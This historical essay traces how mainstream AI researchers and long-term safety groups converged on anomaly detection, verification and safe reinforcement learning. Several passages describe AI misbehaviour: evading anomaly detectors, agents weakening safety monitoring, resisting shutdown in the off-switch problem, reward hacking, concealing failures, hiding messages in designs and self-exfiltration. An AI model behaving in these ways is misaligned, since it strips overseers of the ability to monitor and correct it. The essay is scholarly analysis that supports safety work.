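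The first objection to relying on anomaly detection is that its guarantee is, as Liu and colleagues wrote, "not appropriate for adversarial settings", because it assumes that unfamiliar objects come from a fixed source. An insect does not choose its appearance to get past the detector, but a system that could predict its own anomaly scores could choose only actions that fall below the threshold. A detector that had caught 99% of the unfamiliar actions in the sample would then catch none, and the old measurements of *T* and *F* would not reveal the failure. By MIRI's standard, such a detector is not a safeguard. The second objection is that anomaly detection measures unfamiliarity, not harm, and a capable system can pursue a harmful aim in familiar surroundings through a series of steps that each look normal.

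The organisational advice also has this problem, at least partly. The crew of an aircraft carrier all want the planes to land safely. According to Dietterich's slides, a trusted AI system must act for its team's goals, keep the team informed and return control when it cannot do so. The slides offer no method for making a capable system meet these obligations. A system with its own aims could also misuse the power to halt operations when it judges the humans overconfident.

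Dietterich's organisational work is nevertheless more useful than the detectors against a system that undermines its own monitoring. When OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring in 2026, they could also have switched off an anomaly detector within their reach, but people at the company still found out. Dietterich's advice can work against such a system as long as some of the checks, and the people who act on them, stay beyond its control.

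## Three meetings in May and June 2016

Over five weeks in early summer 2016, Dietterich presented his work on unknown unknowns at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, at a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in New York, and at a meeting in Pittsburgh that the White House co-sponsored. Much the same technical problems came up at all three, but the participants had very different reasons for caring about them.

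### The colloquium at MIRI

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, hosted the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI from 27 May to 17 June. Entry was free, and the hosts provided food and paid some travel and hotel costs. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* (2016) says they wanted people with different approaches to discuss "AI robustness and reliability" and focus on technical questions that "appear tractable today".

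More than 50 people from 25 institutions came, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), though only about 15 were there on an average day. MIRI invited many of the same academics that FLI funded. Seven of the 17 colloquium speakers led projects that FLI had funded the year before: Christiano, Ermon, Rossi, Russell, Selman, Steunebrink and Wellman. Alan Fern of Oregon State University presented work he was doing with Dietterich under Dietterich's FLI grant.

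The weekly themes were transparency, robustness, how to specify what people want, and how agents deal with other agents. Some talks would have suited any AI conference. Stefano Ermon of Stanford described statistical methods with guaranteed accuracy, and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan spoke about automated traders in financial markets. Others were about machines that did not yet exist. Jim Babcock spoke about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of intellectual tasks. He warned that a misbehaving AGI might tamper with its own test environment to reach the internet or falsify the results. MIRI published abstracts for 14 of the talks, and four of the abstracts mention AI that is general, "strong" or arbitrarily intelligent.

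Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley doctoral student, turned one long-term worry into a problem that any AI researcher could study. He wanted a machine that does useful work and still lets people switch it off. Suppose a robot is unsure whether its owner would like an action. It estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 points to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If the robot simply acts, the owner's expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it switches itself off, the gain is 0. If it proposes the action and leaves the switch to an owner who never makes mistakes, the owner will stop only a bad action, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. A robot designed to do what its owner wants therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

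The robot loses this reason to defer when it is certain how much its action is worth. If it is certain that the action is worth 10, and the owner wrongly presses the switch one time in twenty, then leaving the switch to the owner is worth 9.5 and acting regardless is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell showed that a robot with no doubt about human preferences will either resist correction or be useless if the person is even slightly fallible. His argument doesn't need superintelligence, yet it explains why a machine might resist correction at all, a step Dietterich and Horvitz had left out in 2015. It also has the uncomfortable consequence that a robot that keeps learning what people want will have less and less reason to defer to them.

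MIRI reported that the weekend workshop on specifying preferences drew the most excitement. Participants also built small test environments for OpenAI's Gym, a standard toolkit for training reinforcement-learning agents, to illustrate problems such as interruptibility. Krueger, who later wrote of the "sanitized" version of safety, was one of these participants.

### The workshop in New York

On 23 June, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held a one-day workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, which Steinhardt's FLI grant helped pay for. The six organisers were Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford, Dietterich, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and two MIRI researchers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor.

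The organisers' call for papers, *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), names autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants as the uses that make reliability urgent. It asks for approaches that can provide guarantees, "ensuring AI systems are robust and beneficial in the long run". MIRI had used nearly the same words about its colloquium. They are the closest the call comes to discussing long-term AI risk, though an engineer could take "the long run" to mean a product's working life. The call does not mention superintelligence, human-level AI or extinction.

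Several questions in the call suited both traditions. One was how an agent should act in "radically new contexts", especially if it is uncertain about its loss function, the formula that scores its mistakes. That question applies to both a surgical robot facing an unusual patient and Hadfield-Menell's robot. Another was how to give people tools to "meaningfully intervene" when something goes wrong.

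FLI's page on Dietterich's project summarises the discussions, all of which concerned reliability. Participants considered how to estimate causes from medical records, how to defend classifiers against attackers who corrupt training or test data, and how to train reinforcement-learning agents to avoid rare bad outcomes when their model of the world may be wrong. They also discussed how to guarantee that a learned policy obeys rules about the order of events, such as never entering a room before checking that it is empty. They recommended a "red team" that tries to poison the data.

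According to Kumar, Dietterich thought a research community was "coalescing nicely around these questions". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, attributes the same assessment to Liang in the same words, so the two organisers probably shared a single judgement. They were also reporting to the funder. "These questions" were the technical ones, and neither man described the community as agreeing about anything else.

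In a talk to effective altruists that year, published by MIRI as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor explained MIRI's own reason for taking part. She said future AGI might well share many qualities with present-day machine learning, so it made sense to ask how such systems could "robustly act as intended". On that view, a good answer for surgical robots could be a first step toward one for much more powerful systems.

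### The White House and Carnegie Mellon

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy arranged four public workshops on AI in 2016. It held the one on safety and control with Carnegie Mellon University on 28 June. The university ran a technical workshop the day before, co-sponsored by its research group on the science of security. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) said that many technical leaders saw confidence in AI's safety as the main limit on its use, and gave the example of an autonomous vehicle driving through highway roadworks on a rainy night. Spice's *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (2016) reported that William Scherlis, the organiser, saw a "window of opportunity" to make safety part of AI engineering while the practice was still forming.

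The speakers came from universities, companies and government bodies, including DARPA, the intelligence research agency IARPA and the National Security Council. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Horvitz and Tom Mitchell on the first day and Dietterich and Manuela Veloso on the second. All four had served on AAAI's 2008–09 panel. Richard Mallah of FLI was the only speaker from an organisation devoted to existential risk.

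One attendee, who shared the long-term worry, published notes on both days. The attendee admitted selecting whatever was relevant to controlling advanced AI, so the notes make that subject look more prominent than it was. They record the attendee's impressions of the talks and of conversations with about a dozen people from outside the existential-risk organisations.

By this account, most people at the meeting did not regard long-term control of AI as a serious issue. Ed Felten, the White House official who had conceived the event, thought neither a robot apocalypse nor mass unemployment was likely. Many speakers did fear the public's reaction to an accident. Andrew Moore, who led computer science at Carnegie Mellon, said that AI could soon save many lives but that a single accident might lead to a freeze on research, and he spoke of the next 12 to 24 months. Andrew Grotto of the National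 Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops, which Europe had largely failed to adopt after a public backlash. People with this concern did not welcome talk of extinction, because it could cause the panic they wanted to avoid.

Horvitz raised superintelligence anyway. He amused the audience by calling it the elephant in the room and the reason some people had come. He said scientists would have to engage with the public's fears and with the experts who shared them, but he did not say whether he thought the fears were reasonable.

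Mallah spoke on what he called medium-term safety. He discussed the subgoals that a complex system might acquire on the way to its main goal, and said that an error in just one aspect of a system's values could have very bad results. The audience was quiet and respectful, but the observer sensed that some people dismissed him as one of the superintelligence crowd, and nobody asked about his ideas in the discussion afterward. Mitchell, the next speaker, did credit him with a reliability engineer's point, that systems that keep learning cannot be tested in the ordinary way before release.

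The observer concluded that none of the sceptics seemed to know the arguments about control, but later admitted to not having asked any of them. The claim is certainly wrong about Horvitz and Dietterich, who had both written about those arguments. The observer's report of the general mood is more believable, because it matches what AAAI told the White House that year.

### Long-term concerns as extreme accidents

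Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain and now the head of Anthropic, offered the Pittsburgh audience a way to work on safety without settling the dispute. According to the same notes, he thought the public paid too much attention to AGI and superintelligence. He described the long-term concerns as "extreme versions of accident risk". He thought it was too early to work on them directly, and said anyone who wanted to deal with them should start with the safety of current systems.

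His talk mostly summarised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind the five research problems that Olah had announced. It defines an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from a wrong objective, a careless learning process or another mistake in building the system. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office:

| Problem | What the robot might do |
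|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is quicker |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone, because it cannot ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use a harsh factory cleaner in the office |

Amodei and his co-authors wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They called the people worried about superintelligence the "Futurist Community", and hoped their own empirical work would help with both short-term and long-term risks.

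Bostrom's paper-clip machine fits this definition of an accident, so Amodei's description was literally correct, but "extreme" suggests only a difference of degree. When a cleaning robot blinds itself, somebody notices and repairs the reward, whereas the loss-of-control argument is about a system that would prevent the repair. Starting with current systems will help with that case only if methods developed on weak systems still work on stronger ones. The paper mentions an agent that stops people from shutting it down only in passing, as "an interesting problem in its own right".

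### How one vocabulary served different premises

The Pittsburgh observer thought that Amodei's paper was essentially similar to a lot of MIRI's work but in different language, and that mainstream researchers had received it much better. The paper partly supports the comparison. Amodei and colleagues present reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", an older term for an agent taking control of its own reward signal, and they note that MIRI had already studied wireheading at "a more philosophical level".

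The terms both groups could use described a failure without specifying how capable the system was. Dietterich and Horvitz's speeding car and Bostrom's paper-clip machine could both have a misspecified objective. Dietterich's "unknown unknowns" were gaps in the system's model, but long-term researchers also worried about gaps in the designers' model, above all the strategies a clever system might find. Both groups could support research on "unknown unknowns" without noticing this difference.

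The word "transparency" could cover quite different aims. Dietterich gave the overview talk at MIRI's weekend workshop on the subject. His slides, *Issues Concerning AI Transparency* (Dietterich, 2016), list four reasons to want it: trust, better interaction between people and machines, collaboration among machines, and software engineering. He recalled that customers for 1980s expert systems had insisted on a feature that explained the program's reasoning, and then never used it. He observed that people start to trust a system after very little experience, perhaps because they overestimate how general its knowledge is. He thought a good explanation let a user predict what the system would do and when it would ask for help, and know when not to rely on it.

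At the same colloquium, other participants discussed how a powerful AI system could convey complicated beliefs and reasons to people through interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a far stronger prover that it has no reason to trust, and catches false claims with high probability without redoing the prover's work. MIRI gave the reason for such distrust in its description of the following week, warning that systems able to plan may have "incentives to conceal failures" if people would respond by shutting them down.

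Transparency can mean that users can understand an honest but complicated machine, or that people can catch a machine that is misleading them. Some research serves both purposes. Dietterich asked how to ensure that an explanation is faithful to the system's mechanism, and suggested changing one component to see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. That test would expose a sloppy explanation and might expose a deceptive one. His preferred measure of success, whether users can predict the system's behaviour, works only for the first kind of transparency, because a system that hides its aims could be predictable until it acts on them.

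The shared vocabulary also appeared in replies to the White House, which had asked the public for advice on AI. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints parts of these replies. X, the Google company that developed experimental products, endorsed the problems in Amodei's paper, including scalable oversight and reward hacking, as the right ones for making "better and safer real-world products". Bostrom also recommended research on those two problems, saying it held "special promise for addressing long term concerns". AAAI wanted a funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and said in the same submission that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence.

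In October the White House concluded that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. It said the best preparation was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while investing in some research on longer-term capabilities.

That was a reasonable reading of the submissions, since most of the technical requests overlapped, but it holds less well for what only one side wanted. The common programme consisted of topics that both groups would have chosen anyway. Critch, writing for MIRI, argued that machine-learning researchers usually build something and see what happens, and that nobody should approach a superintelligent machine that way. He wanted a theory that could predict such a machine's behaviour before anyone ran it, "even in testing phases". An engineer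 who expects to learn from tests has little use for a theory like that. Babcock's containment problem and the colloquium's sessions on logical counterfactuals (what would follow if a fixed mathematical fact were different) were also missing from the New York call for papers.

### The workshops of December 2016 and August 2017

The organisers repeated the New York workshop twice and kept some of its terms in the later calls for papers. Liang, Steinhardt and Weller also organised the second workshop, at the NIPS conference in Barcelona, but neither Dietterich nor anyone from MIRI was an organiser again.

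| Workshop | Organisers | Subjects in the call |
|---|---|---|
| ICML, June 2016 | Critch, Dietterich, Liang, Steinhardt, Taylor, Weller | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring |
| NIPS, December 2016 | Duvenaud, Hadfield-Menell, Liang, Steinhardt, Weller | The same, plus awareness and value learning |
| ICML, August 2017 | Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Steinhardt, Weller | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring, value alignment, reward hacking, human factors |

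"Awareness" meant a system's ability to recognise its own limits, which was Dietterich's speciality. "Value learning" was a favourite subject of the long-term researchers, and Bostrom had recommended it to the White House. In the December *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) asked whether people could make sure that a system "reflects the values of the humans who use it". He also asked about autonomous systems operating at a scale where "human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible". But the call no longer included the phrase about the long run, and it gave the workshop's purpose as strengthening "reliability engineering for machine learning systems".

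Most of the known programme in Barcelona fitted that description. The invited talks included Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI on *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016) and Martin Zinkevich on *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, 2016). A panel debated *What are the challenges to making machine learning reliable in practice?* (NeurIPS). Yet CSER, one of the sponsors, described the workshop's 29 papers as "cutting-edge papers in AI safety". Goodfellow had also told the White House that "over the very long term" AI systems would need to understand and share their users' values, and that public money could help researchers to start early. People with long-term motives were clearly involved, but they did not put those motives in the call.

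The third workshop's organisers adopted more of the long-term researchers' terms. In *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* (Weller and colleagues, 2017), they asked how to make an objective "immune to reward hacking", and what happens to a system's guarantees if its users are "suboptimal or even adversarial". The suboptimal user resembles the fallible owner in Hadfield-Menell's off-switch problem. The organisers' stated reason for the workshop was still the reliability of self-driving cars and surgical assistants.

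Leaving out the long-term motive may have been tactful, since the audience in Pittsburgh had shown how researchers might react to it. Steinhardt helped organise all three workshops and later took the long-term risk seriously in public. Near the end, the first 2016 call listed MIRI among the organisers' affiliations, and the second listed the Center for the Study of Existential Risk among the sponsors. The 2017 call mentioned neither.

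## Formal verification researchers

The guarantee for Dietterich's detectors holds only if nobody chooses inputs to fool them. A mathematical proof covers every case within its assumptions, including the one an adversary would pick. This is closer to what MIRI wanted from a safeguard, because a proof does not rely on a system failing to find a way around it. MIRI began interviewing verification researchers before the 2015 open letter, when those researchers were working on trains, aircraft and operating systems.

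### What a proof about a neural network establishes

A neural network consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Consider one unit with two inputs, the first between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The unit subtracts the second from the first and replaces a negative result with zero:

output = max(0, first − second)

The output is largest when the first input is at its highest and the second at its lowest, so it cannot exceed 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Its smallest value is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. This argument covers every possible pair of inputs, while testing a million pairs would still miss infinitely many.

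The same method gives poorer results as networks grow. If a second unit computes max(0, 0.5 − first + second), its output lies between 0 and 0.4. When a third unit adds the two outputs, the method puts the maximum at 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The sum is actually always 0.5, because one output falls by as much as the other rises. A verifier using this method could not confirm that the sum stays below 0.6, although it does.

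An exact method can split the problem into cases by whether each unit's output is zero or positive. But *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 units. Practical tools have to find bounds tight enough to be useful without checking every combination.

A flawless proof about the first unit still depends on its assumptions. If a faulty sensor sends 0.7 as the first input, the output can reach 0.6 and the theorem does not apply. The proof also doesn't show what 0.5 means in practice, so if that number sets the pressure on a car's brakes, an engineer has to know whether the pressure is safe.

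### The specification problem

Researchers can easily write "the output never exceeds 0.5" as a formula, but nobody knows how to do the same for "the system does what people want", because people cannot list everything they want in every situation, let alone define it mathematically.

Much simpler requirements have the same problem. A car's vision system should recognise pedestrians, but no formula separates images of pedestrians from all other images. Researchers therefore often verify a substitute property, such as that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of a given picture changes slightly. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow can pass this check if it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the picture.

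Verification has worked best where engineers can spell out the requirement. The research priorities document attached to the Future of Life Institute's open letter gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do). Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The document suggests verifying the parts of an AI system separately and combining the guarantees, but notes that researchers lacked a formal "algebra" for defining and comparing such designs.

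### MIRI's interviews with verification researchers

In 2013 and 2014 MIRI published interviews with people who build software that must not fail, including André Platzer, who won an FLI grant in 2015. His tool KeYmaera proves properties of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with separate decisions. For example, a train's speed changes smoothly, but its controller decides at particular moments whether to brake.

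In *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Platzer separated verification from validation, much as FLI's priorities document later separated verification from validity. His methods mainly serve verification. For validation he pointed to "deep assumption tracking", the computer scientist John Rushby's term for keeping track of the assumptions in a system's design. Platzer was not convinced that autonomous robots would need decision theory, the mathematics of choosing between uncertain outcomes, though he accepted that they might. MIRI considered decision theory central to understanding advanced AI, so the two sides did not agree on what sort of machine they would have to verify.

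Another interviewee told MIRI that nobody was likely to repeat a large software proof on a program not designed for proof. He expected that this might change in five to ten years as techniques improved, but he did not think verifying finished programs was desirable, because a serious problem found that late may be impossible to fix. He agreed with a colleague who had called the practice "post-mortem verification". His advice is hard to apply to modern AI because engineers choose a network's architecture, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody designs those to be easy to reason about.

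A third interview covered the labour that proofs require. In it, Aaron Tomb of the software company Galois described a DARPA programme to spread verification work among a crowd of people, as Galois noted in *Crowd-sourcing Software Verification*. MIRI also interviewed Johann Schumann, a NASA researcher. MIRI's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* describes his work on verifying air traffic control algorithms and adaptive systems, which change as they run. An adaptive flight controller somewhat resembles the self-modifying AI that concerned MIRI, since a proof about either system may not apply once the system has changed.

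### Proofs about programs and proofs about successors

FLI's 2015 grants funded verification research with very different purposes. Platzer received $200,000 to speed up the verification of AI-based physical systems. Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016) gives his reasons, which concern cars, aircraft and robots that work with people. Platzer wrote that these have "huge potential for making the world a better place" but put considerable responsibility on their designers.

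Alex Aiken of Stanford wanted to check machine learning programs themselves. In his summary, which the Future of Life Institute published with the others, he noted that a mistake in an ordinary program often makes it crash, while a mistake in a learning program may only make its answers slightly worse, and its programmers may blame the data. He proposed to build a system that takes a probabilistic model of beliefs about the world, writes a program to update those beliefs as evidence arrives, and proves that the program obeys the laws of probability, though not that the original beliefs were true. His team would do this for several standard algorithms, each of which needs its own definition of "correct".

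Ramana Kumar, then at Cambridge, also wanted to use theorem-proving software, but on a problem that an intelligence explosion would raise. A self-improving machine should modify itself only if it knows that its successor will act safely.

Suppose an agent reasons from a set of axioms, T, and acts only when T proves an action safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it must show that whatever T proves safe really is safe. This is difficult because an inconsistent T can prove any action safe, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently strong T cannot prove its own consistency.

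Löb's theorem, a related result, shows why an agent can't solve this problem by adopting axioms that include general trust in their own proofs. If T proves "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe", then T also proves that the action is safe. An agent with such axioms could therefore prove every action safe. An agent could instead give its successor weaker axioms that T can prove sound, but each successor would have to weaken them further, and after enough generations they would be too weak to reason with.

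In his slides, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar explained that one long-term problem in MIRI's 2014 agenda "happened to seem to align with my expertise". Mathematicians had partial solutions on paper, and he proposed to implement them in software and to interest other theorem-proving researchers in the problem.

People interested in the two kinds of verification did meet. In April 2016, Kumar attended a three-day MIRI workshop on self-reference and formal verification with seven others, including Daniel Selsam of Stanford, who later used theorem proving to check the algorithms that train machine learning models.

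Bas Steunebrink shared the fear of superintelligence but did not favour proofs. His project at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, assumed that machines would surpass people and modify themselves. In his summary, he dismissed the usual proofs about such machines as "not proving much at all", because they rest on idealised assumptions about the world and run into Löb's theorem. He preferred machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep only those that experience supports. This avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem, but a machine that understood it was being tested could behave well until the test ended.

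### The programme for verified AI

The most influential academic programme began as a response to a call for white papers from the organisers of the June 2016 Pittsburgh workshop. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) described the obstacles to applying existing verification methods to AI. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry were all at Berkeley, and Sadigh later moved to Stanford.

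A conventional verifier takes a model of the system (*S*), a model of its environment (*E*) and a property the system should have (Φ), and checks whether *S*, operating in *E*, satisfies Φ. If not, it usually supplies a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends in the failure. Seshia and his co-authors argued that AI makes all three inputs hard to write down. The table is based on their October 2017 revision and uses their main example, a self-driving or partly self-driving car.

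| Challenge | Difficulty for the car | Principle they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list every relevant feature of rush-hour traffic | Identify the assumptions that safety depends on, monitor them while driving, and learn from data |
| Specification | No precise definition separates people from other objects | Specify what the whole car must do, and settle for approximate specifications of learned parts |
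| Modelling systems that learn | A network has a great many parameters and may change with new data | Replace it with a simpler abstraction, and have it explain its predictions |
| Computing tools | Continuous motion mixes with separate decisions, and safety is partly a matter of degree | Generate random but realistic tests, and verify quantities as well as yes-or-no properties |
| Correctness by construction | No theory covers combinations of learned and ordinary parts | Build components from specifications, and combine proofs made in advance with checks on the road |

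Their second principle addresses the specification problem. "When the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem!" they wrote. Engineers who cannot define a pedestrian can still require that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object. This works well for collisions, because distance is measurable. It helps less with an assistant that answers questions or manages somebody's affairs, where harm has no such simple measure.

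The first principle deals with assumptions that may fail. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second, reacts in half a second and can slow by 8 metres a second every second. It needs 35 metres to stop, 10 to react and 25 to brake. If its sensors detect every stationary obstacle 50 metres away, an engineer can prove that it will stop in time. On a wet road the braking rate might be only 4, and the car would need 60 metres. The proof was correct, but its assumption about the road no longer holds. A car that measures its grip can detect the change and slow down. It cannot monitor an assumption that its designers did not know they had made, so the problem of Dietterich's unknown unknowns remains.

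A more cautious model of the environment does not solve the problem either. If the model allows every other driver to swerve at any moment, almost any manoeuvre can end in a crash, and the verifier produces many useless warnings.

By 2022 Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had expanded the five principles to fifteen, three for each challenge. They had also released two open-source tools, VerifAI and Scenic, which people had applied to industrial driving and aerospace systems. The problem had grown too. Their networks had up to 60 million parameters, and the number of possible 1,000-by-600-pixel camera images had more than four million digits. They accepted that a system in the open world would always meet some environments that nobody had a proof for, and wanted verified backup controllers to take over when a learned one failed.

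The 2016 paper names errors in AI software, cyberattacks and the safety of AI-based systems as the risks that had made verification urgent. It cites the open letter, Dietterich and Horvitz's article and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but does not discuss superintelligence. The NSF and a research centre sponsored by DARPA and the semiconductor industry funded the authors. Seshia and three colleagues nonetheless presented tests of neural networks for driving at the 2017 workshop on reliable machine learning, a venue they shared with long-term safety researchers.

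### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, the long-term safety researchers Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that building machines to provably satisfy human requirements is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". They expected advanced AI to make this feasible soon by finding proofs and helping people understand the inside of neural networks. In 2008, Omohundro had supplied part of the argument that people could lose control of AI.

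A year later the two traditions wrote a paper together. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) has seventeen authors. Tegmark, Omohundro, Russell and Bengio are among them, as is David Dalrymple, who was about to spend British public money on the idea. So are Seshia and several other established academics in verification and logic, including Clark Barrett, Alessandro Abate, Joseph Halpern and Jeannette Wing. They define a family of approaches with three components:

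1. A safety specification states which effects on the world are acceptable. It need not describe everything people want. It might only forbid an AI system to copy itself to other computers, change its own code or communicate outside certain channels.
2. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. Without one, engineers can restrict only what the system outputs, whereas they care about what happens as a result.
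3. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a proven limit on the probability that it does not.

These are Φ, *E* and the verifier from Seshia's programme, but *E* now covers as much of the world as a powerful system might affect, rather than a stretch of road. The paper grades specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, so researchers can make progress without a complete account of human values. Its supporters expect AI to write most of the world model and search for the proofs, which can take enormous effort. They expect a simple program to check each proof mechanically, so people need not trust the AI that found it.

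The weak point is the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a thousand, but there is a 5% chance that the model omits something that could cause one. The proof then supports an overall limit of only about 5.1%, since 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.05095. Improving the proof would hardly lower that figure without a better model or evidence that the existing one is sound, and that evidence has to come from observation. Supporters reply that a monitor can put the system into a safe mode when the world departs from the model, and that engineers already rely on imperfect models when they verify aircraft controllers. But an aircraft controller does not search for ways around its designers' model, as an advanced AI might.

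Readers who discussed the paper doubted the specification as well. One saw no plausible case for a specification that was both sufficient and achievable. He asked for a rule that would let an AI system radically change a person's ideas but not drive the person insane. A system cautious enough to satisfy every reasonable reading of such a rule might do nothing. A malicious system could also hide harmful messages in the details of an engineering design while proving that the design met every requirement.

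A defender of the approach conceded that it would most likely fail by doing nothing. He suggested restricting such systems to tasks that people can specify. One example was robots that install solar panels without harming animals or damaging buildings, and that speak to people only from a fixed script. His reply is persuasive for the robots, but it leaves the general-purpose assistants that AI companies sell without guarantees for now. Dietterich, who thought in 2025 that proofs were almost hopeless for anything but narrow components, would have disputed little of this.

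### Whether the academics changed their premises

The joint paper includes arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and the academics who signed on to it were endorsing a text far more explicit than the 2015 letter. Their own work from shortly before was quite different. In slides from 2021, Seshia attributed the growing concern about safety to neural networks that are easy to fool and to accidents, some of them fatal, involving self-driving cars. Wing (2022), in *Trustworthy AI*, asked a security conference why anyone should trust AI, and cited research on deceived vision systems and journalists' investigations of biased software. She was concerned with "life-critical consequences for people and society", which could include medical errors as well as catastrophes.

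Neither Seshia nor Wing had to abandon these reasons to sign *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its abstract describes safety as crucial for highly autonomous and generally intelligent systems, "or systems used in safety-critical contexts", which would include cars. The paper also counts their earlier work as examples of the approach.

They may still have changed their minds. Language models improved enormously in those two years, and Bengio, their co-author, explained publicly that he had come to take the long-term risk seriously. But a joint paper by seventeen people does not show which arguments convinced which of them. Co-authorship is better evidence of someone's views than a signature on a letter, since co-authors normally help to write or revise the text, but it is much weaker evidence than a personal statement like Bengio's.

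Eric McCarthy works on ACL2, a long-established theorem prover, at the Kestrel Institute in California. On his staff page, he calls for verification of the software that runs AI models "as soon as possible", to prevent theft, misuse and "model self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its owner's control. He gives both an old security problem, theft, and a long-term one, self-exfiltration, as reasons for the same proofs.

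### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to an early version of its web page, the programme had £59 million to develop "the safety standards we need for transformational AI", and little research had gone into quantitative guarantees.

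The original plan had two main technical parts. The first was to create a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, and the second was to develop the AI to use them. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the researchers funded to work on the theory. Nicola Gambino of Manchester proposed "a unified semantics for safeguarded AI". Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard of Kent proposed *Modal Types for Quantitative Analysis of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs*, a title that would fit a programming languages conference. As with FLI's grants, academics could join a programme about transformational AI by working on problems in their own field. ARIA also funded six teams from law, economics, philosophy and other subjects to study how specifications could reflect what a society values.

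In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple cancelled the next stage of the machine learning work. He told ARIA (2025) that he would probably have selected no team. After seeing the last four or five leading models, he believed that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would "come online soon by default". The decision supports one prediction of the guaranteed safe AI camp, that AI would make proofs much easier to produce, but it is not evidence about whether anyone can write the specifications or the world models.

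Dalrymple has since handed the programme to Nora Ammann, another co-author of the joint paper. The ARIA announcement describes a "shift toward application", probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. In her revised thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the 2024 version aimed to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in business-critical and safety-critical settings. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including the code on millions of Android devices. It also has an open call for further proposals, with quarterly reviews.

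Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, started DARPA's HACMS programme, which used formal methods to build vehicle software that was hard to hack. MIRI interviewed her about it in January 2014. A programme that began with transformational AI has since moved towards the kind of engineering she was doing then. The long-term side has thus moved towards reliability research, at least in its choice of problems.

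Containing AI agents, one of the new aims, serves both traditions unusually well. Engineers can write "this program cannot read that file" as a formula without knowing the program's goals, and a proof of it holds however capable the program is, provided the hardware behaves as modeled. Verified software could have prevented some of the flaws that agents exploit. It would not stop an agent with a stolen password, because a system designed to admit anyone with the right password meets its specification when it admits the agent.

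## Safe reinforcement learning researchers

Engineers can prove that a program never reads a certain file. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually aim for statistical limits on harm instead, because an agent that learns by trial and error may do harm before anyone has a finished program to verify, and because it may work in an environment that nobody can describe exactly, such as a patient's metabolism.

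### A limit on average harm

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy. In the most common safe method, a separate score, the cost, measures harm. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) states the problem in its standard form, which it credits to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman:

maximise *J*ᵣ(π) subject to *J*c(π) ≤ *d*

Here *J*ᵣ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, *J*c(π) is its expected total cost, and *d* is the most cost that people will accept.

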